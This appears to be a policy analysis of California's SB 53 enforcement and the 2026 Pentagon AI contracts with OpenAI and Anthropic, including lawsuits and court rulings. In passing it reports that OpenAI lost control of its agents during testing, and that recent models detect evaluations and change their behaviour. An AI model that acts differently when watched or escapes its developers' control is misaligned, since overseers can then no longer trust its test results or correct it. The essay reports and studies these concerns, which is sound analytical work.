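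California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds very much like a violation of SB 53, but under that law the attorney general can seek only a capped penalty. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

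OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. According to the complaint, however, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

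Private groups are also turning to older laws, since they can't collect penalties under SB 53. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits have asked a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). SB 53 doesn't block such suits, because it expressly preserves people's rights under other laws.

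### Thinner documents and easier comparisons

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write fewer rules. Anthropic's response to SB 53 is the best evidence for this. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The state can enforce this framework, but its promises are vaguer than those in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding protections attached to them.

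A company that splits its promises between an SB 53 framework and a separate voluntary policy may limit its legal exposure less than it hopes. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, whatever the company calls them. The attorney general could argue that a detailed voluntary policy also fits that definition. A company that lied about following its voluntary policy could still violate the law's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

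Other changes are harder to attribute to the law. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and xAI dropped its limit on dishonesty, after SB 53 took effect. But Anthropic gave other reasons, and Google's retreat in 2025 came before the law. A $1 million penalty also seems too small to explain much by itself, although a company might worry more about the publicity and the lawsuit.

OpenAI's new framework is evidence on the other side. It covers loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't, and sets out protections for each risk tier. Its four categories are the four risks that signatories to the EU's Code must assess. This suggests that companies will write about a danger that regulators name, even one the companies would have left out of a document they designed alone. The framework also gave the Midas Project commitments to check, because anyone could compare the protections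 promised for each tier with the reports on the new models.

Comparing documents has limits, since outsiders mostly see what companies choose to publish about their tests. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, also warns that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behavior. A developer could therefore follow its framework, report the results truthfully and still understate the danger.

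The main disagreement is over who should write the standards. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whose view Gallagher summarizes, thinks SB 53's lack of detailed rules is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know which rules are best. Ziosi similarly describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies, with companies contributing their expertise and public bodies checking their claims. Gallagher objects that checking is of little use if the company wrote rules that are easy to meet. She points to American accounting, where an independent expert board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

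Legislators could get part of the benefit without choosing the technical standards themselves. They could require every framework to state which test result would cross each threshold and what the company would then do, but let each company set its own thresholds. They could also require 90 days' notice before a company weakens a threshold or its planned response. A company could still choose a lax threshold, but everyone could see how lax it was, and the attorney general could prove much more easily that the company had ignored it.

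## The tests applied to the 2026 Pentagon contracts

Under SB 53, AI companies write safety rules that California can enforce against them. The Pentagon's 2026 AI contracts partly reverse this, because some of the limits OpenAI announced on military use of its models refer to policies the military writes itself.

Tillipman traces the dispute to January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The Pentagon had been asking Anthropic for such a clause since the previous fall. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the agencies' terms of use were looser than the public's and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence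 collection. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, but not its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

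OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon the same day, after a few days of negotiation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Users organized a boycott, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. On March 2, OpenAI published additional wording on surveillance.

### OpenAI's clauses one by one

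OpenAI's agreement lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes" and then lists limits. The table compares American law at the time of signing with the limits that OpenAI has published or described.

| Limit | Law at signing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy "requires human control" | No statute bans these weapons, and Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Restates |
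| Testing of autonomous systems under the January 2023 directive | The directive already requires it | Restates at first, and probably freezes |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Surveillance law already sets constraints | Restates |
| No domestic law enforcement except where the law permits it | The Posse Comitatus Act generally keeps the military out of it | Restates |
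| No intentional domestic surveillance (March 2) | Some is legal, often with a court order | Undeterminable |
| No deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data (March 2) | No statute forbids buying the data | Probably adds |
| No use by the Pentagon's intelligence agencies without a new agreement (March 2) | No law keeps these agencies from using commercial AI | Adds, if it is binding |

OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every strike. A drone that chose its own targets could comply if senior officials had approved the design and a commander had judged the conditions right for launching it. The clause would not stop the Pentagon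 from using OpenAI's model in such a drone. Because the directive requires human judgment rather than human control, a Pentagon lawyer could also argue that the clause covers very little.

The next sentence of the contract requires rigorous testing and cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023. That date is the best evidence in the published text for OpenAI's claim that its contract freezes the current rules. It could soon matter, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. If the new version required less testing, OpenAI could still insist on the old standard. But only the sentence on testing includes the date. The clause on human control refers just to "Department policy", so a new policy could change its meaning unless an unpublished part of the contract prevents that.

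For intelligence work, the Pentagon promises to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), Executive Order 12333 and its own directives, all of which it already had to follow. FISA generally requires a court order to wiretap people in the United States for foreign intelligence. The executive order, issued in 1981, governs how intelligence agencies collect information about Americans, and any president can amend it.

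The years in that list are poor evidence of a freeze, because they are part of the statutes' names. Congress has amended both statutes many times, so treating the years as cutoffs would bring back the original FISA of 1978. Nobody would have wanted that, since it was written before most people knew about email. The clause gives no date for the executive order.

The ban on "unconstrained monitoring" adds nothing either. The Pentagon could monitor millions of people under a single constraint, such as deleting the results after five years, and say that its monitoring was constrained. The clause also ends with "as consistent with these authorities", which refers to the same list of laws.

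OpenAI's limit on domestic law enforcement bans only what the law already bans. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars the armed forces from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it. OpenAI's clause bans domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by" that act and other applicable law. If a president lawfully sent troops into a city under the Insurrection Act, the clause would not stop them from using OpenAI's model there.

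The additions of March 2 are harder to classify. In the first, the Pentagon agrees that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. This could ban much surveillance that is legal, such as court-authorized surveillance of a suspected spy in Ohio. But the sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so it could also prohibit only what those laws already prohibit. Tillipman leans toward the narrower reading, because the agreement generally defines its limits by reference to laws and policies that the government interprets.

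Tillipman's other concern is the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the model to map everyone in contact with a foreign shipping company, and the answer includes detailed profiles of 3,000 Americans. The analyst wanted to investigate the company, so the Pentagon could say that any surveillance of Americans was incidental. OpenAI has not published a definition of "domestic surveillance" that would settle whether this case counts.

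### Purchased data and the excluded agencies

The other sentence that OpenAI published on March 2 is more specific. It records the Pentagon's understanding that the limit covers deliberate tracking and monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Without the clause, the Pentagon could lawfully buy phone-location data and use OpenAI's model to identify everyone who protested outside an army base.

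The reference to purchased data also suggests that the limit as a whole is more than a promise by the Pentagon to avoid illegal surveillance. If that were all it promised, the reference would have almost no effect, because no statute forbids these purchases. Judges generally prefer a reading that gives every phrase some effect.

The Pentagon could argue otherwise, because the sentence starts with "For the avoidance of doubt", which lawyers normally use to clarify a promise rather than extend it, and the word "deliberate" raises the same problem as "intentionally". Even so, this sentence, which wasn't in the February version, is the part of OpenAI's published wording most likely to add a constraint.

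According to OpenAI, the Pentagon affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. No law stops the NSA from using commercial AI, and the California court cites news reports that the agency had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model by about April. The exclusion therefore rules out many lawful uses, including harmless ones like translating a foreign newspaper.

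A ban on NSA use would also be easier to enforce than a ban on surveillance, because OpenAI would only need to know whether an NSA analyst had an account, not why the analyst was using it.

But OpenAI has not published a clause containing the exclusion. The "new language" it quotes is only the two sentences on surveillance, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon made a contractual promise or just gave an assurance. OpenAI also hasn't listed the excluded agencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency is presumably excluded, but an intelligence unit within the Army might not be. The parties could also sign the new agreement without telling anyone.

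### OpenAI's other safeguards

OpenAI argues that its deal has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments" because of both the contract's wording and how the models are deployed. It says the contract applies the law as it stood at signing and allows termination, the models stay in the cloud, and OpenAI runs its own safety software and keeps its staff involved.

Freezing the law as of signing would help only if OpenAI could show what that law meant. Tillipman notes that the public can't assess how the freeze works without the full agreement, and that the government will usually be the first to interpret it. A freeze can also make a contract give weaker protection than current law. The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, on phone-location histories, four months after OpenAI signed. If the contract applied only the Fourth Amendment as courts understood it in February,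 a warrantless demand for a few hours of location history could violate the Constitution without breaching the contract. A better clause would apply the law at signing or the current law, whichever was stricter.

OpenAI says that keeping its models in the cloud makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, because such weapons would need a model running on board. This is convincing for a small drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio, but less so for a system that selects targets on a distant server and sends their coordinates to a missile battery. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets for the military campaign in Iran through software made by Palantir. A model that proposes targets can come close to directing weapons, wherever it runs, if the people approving its proposals stop checking them.

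OpenAI's safety software is probably its most useful protection, since it could block a request before anyone acted on the answer. But it is unclear whether OpenAI may block a lawful request, and Altman's comments to employees were not reassuring. He told them that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". If OpenAI had a firm contractual right to block requests, it would have less need to worry about annoying the government.

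OpenAI's staff may notice things an outside supplier would miss. According to The Intercept, a contract amendment dated February 27 provides for OpenAI engineers to help government employees set up and use the system, including at combatant commands, which run military operations. Their documented job is to make the system work for the customer. The published text gives them no power to stop a mission, and secrecy rules would prevent them from telling the public about most breaches.

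OpenAI also says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms. Termination can't undo a misuse, and after February 27 any supplier would have to consider how the Pentagon might retaliate.

### Anthropic's stronger words and weaker controls

Anthropic's two limits went beyond existing law. Its ban on mass surveillance of Americans would stop the Pentagon from using Claude to build profiles of millions of people from purchased data. Its ban on lethal autonomous warfare would rule out weapons that Directive 3000.09 allows.

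Negotiators on both sides understood that Anthropic's terms went beyond existing law. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI had changed surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, complained in a memo that Anthropic wanted to constrain the department "beyond what is in the law".

But Anthropic could do little to enforce its limits. The California court found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. The version of Claude for national security customers recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If a military unit had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company might have learned about it only through news reports.

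OpenAI criticized other companies for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. The court's findings support that criticism in the case of Anthropic's Pentagon deployment. Anthropic had clearer prohibitions, but OpenAI has a much better chance of noticing a breach if its system works as described. The Pentagon has not accepted both from the same company in any public agreement.

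Anthropic's wording also left room for dispute. "Mass" could mean a thousand people or a million, and the two sides could have disagreed over whether a weapon was autonomous if a soldier had ten seconds to cancel its attack. But these disputes would have been about the conduct itself, not about which secret legal opinion the government was following.

### The Pentagon's case for "any lawful use"

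The Pentagon argues that voters choose the people who decide how the military fights, and that nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". If every supplier could add its own limits, soldiers using four companies' models might have to follow four sets of rules, any of which could change in the next contract.

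Reliability is the more practical concern. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, argues that uncertainty is dangerous when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception; no commander would want to make that call during a missile attack. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy, but the example shows why exceptions should be settled in advance.

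Some critics of the Pentagon also dislike leaving these decisions to companies. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI, told The Intercept that it was "a worrying development" for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions, because contracts bind only the parties that sign them and officials can renegotiate them in private.

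The argument from democracy is weaker where elected legislators have not decided the issue. On autonomous weapons, "any lawful use" mostly means any use the Pentagon's directive allows, so the Pentagon sets its own limit. On purchased data, it means the Pentagon may use a gap Congress has left in the law.

One company's refusal also does not stop the government from acting. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The Pentagon would have a stronger case if every leading AI company refused the same lawful use, because the companies would then be setting national policy without a vote.

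### Does a customer's resistance show that a limit adds something?

Anthropic's limits added something to the law, and their wording is more reliable evidence of this than the Pentagon's reaction. The reaction seems like good evidence because a customer has little reason to fight a clause that takes nothing away from it.

The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for years. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review and signed the July 2025 agreement. The limits were no stricter in February 2026, so a change in the Pentagon's plans or leadership explains its resistance better than the wording does.

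Another explanation is that the Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide what counted as mass surveillance. OpenAI says the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, the Pentagon would have had little other reason to object to Anthropic's ban. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk that a supplier would disable a model during an operation. On this view, Anthropic's limits still added something, but the Pentagon was resisting the supplier's power to interpret and enforce them more than the limits themselves.

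The Pentagon also said it no longer trusted Anthropic. Michael's memo mentioned the company's press statements and an occasion when one of its executives questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. A customer that distrusts a supplier may reject a clause it would accept from someone else.

Finally, politics played a part. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" when he banned it. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a national security risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon probably would not have imposed such a severe penalty just before the two sides expected to agree on the wording if the wording had been the only problem.

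A customer's edits to a draft are better evidence of whether a commitment adds to existing law than its anger is. If the customer deletes one phrase and accepts the rest, that phrase probably prohibits something it wants to do. The terms it accepts from other suppliers are also evidence. Three days after cutting off Anthropic, the Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's clause on purchased data. It may have thought that "consistent with applicable laws" left it enough freedom, or it may have been willing to accept a real limit from a supplier it trusted more. The published documents fit both explanations.

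### Two courts reach opposite results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She ruled without a trial because the important facts were undisputed.

The statute in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that the statute was aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company a potential saboteur. She noted that the Pentagon's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, which left "trust" as the only objection specific to Anthropic.

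Lin also found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The four-page assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. Under the ruling, however, it could not respond to a failed negotiation by banning Anthropic across the whole government and ordering contractors to cut all ties with the company. The Pentagon's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the order to contractors.

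On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) (No. 26-1049). The statute in that case defines a supply chain risk more broadly. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for excluding Claude. The restrictions Anthropic builds into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed a use of Claude in an ongoing operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply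 sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

The difference between the statutes explains only part of the disagreement. Lin thought officials had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while Katsas thought they had excluded it for refusing a contract term they considered essential. The judges also gave different weight to Claude's refusals. The incident Lin discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had worked to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

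Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the case summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, while Katsas and Rao stressed how unpredictable AI models are.

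On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

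If the D.C. ruling stands, enforcing its own limits with software will be risky for a supplier. The majority counted Claude's built-in restrictions against Anthropic, even though Anthropic could not operate them remotely on the Pentagon's systems. OpenAI says it can run and update the software that checks the Pentagon's requests. This control makes its promises more credible, but the Pentagon could cite it as a supply chain risk in a future dispute.

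### What outsiders still can't check

Most of this comparison depends on text that OpenAI chose to publish. The contract files that The Intercept obtained and reported on in September 2026 run to more than 400 pages, but the government blacked out many of the parts that matter most. The "System Oversight" section of the February 27 amendment to OpenAI's contract is entirely redacted. It might let OpenAI stop a forbidden use immediately, or only entitle it to a meeting every few months.

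One of the unredacted passages caused a separate dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of the contract under which OpenAI would supply models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. Another document shows that both sides agreed on February 6 to a version with the same version number.

OpenAI says that the released text was a Pentagon draft, and that the company rejected the phrase and never agreed to anything like it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing marked the document as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to send the correct one.

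The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. Its spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract, which would still be true if the parties had signed a contract containing it on February 6 and removed it three weeks later. The February 27 version has a section with the same heading as the disputed passage, but the government redacted the text below it.

A low refusal rate would not prove that OpenAI had abandoned its limits. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for airstrikes, and a military customer would want fewer refusals of that kind. OpenAI could also supply a compliant model and use separate software to block domestic surveillance. Khlaaf, however, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". Settling the question would require the final wording and a list of the requests that OpenAI's software still blocks.

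### Google, xAI and the civilian agencies

Even less is public about the other suppliers. In Google's classified agreement, the reported clause on surveillance and autonomous weapons uses "should not", which is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's March wording. Google also has no veto. If the reports are accurate, Google has stated a preference and left the decision to the Pentagon.

xAI has also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, but there is no published wording to compare with the law. Altman told his employees that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." That is a rival's prediction, not evidence of what xAI signed. The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it received on either company, but it was still waiting for the files on their classified deployments.

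Some clauses in the 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI pass the test of going beyond the law. The companies agreed to forecast the risks of future models, brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and take part in simulated crises. Google was also due to lead seminars on responsible AI. The law did not require this work, and a company that skipped it would break its contract. The clauses could make the Pentagon better informed, but they don't stop it from doing anything. Khlaaf also objects that the companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products.

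Restrictions on civilian agencies may become harder to negotiate. The General Services Administration's draft clause would stop models from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies, extending the "any lawful use" rule to civilian purchases. The clause was still a proposal when Tillipman wrote about it in March 2026.

This could matter more for purchased data than anything in the Pentagon contracts. The federal border and immigration agencies, which have bought phone-location data, are civilian, and OpenAI's promise about commercially acquired information covers only its Pentagon agreement. If an immigration agency bought the same model under the proposed clause and asked it to track people with brokers' data, the model would have to comply unless the law forbade the tracking.
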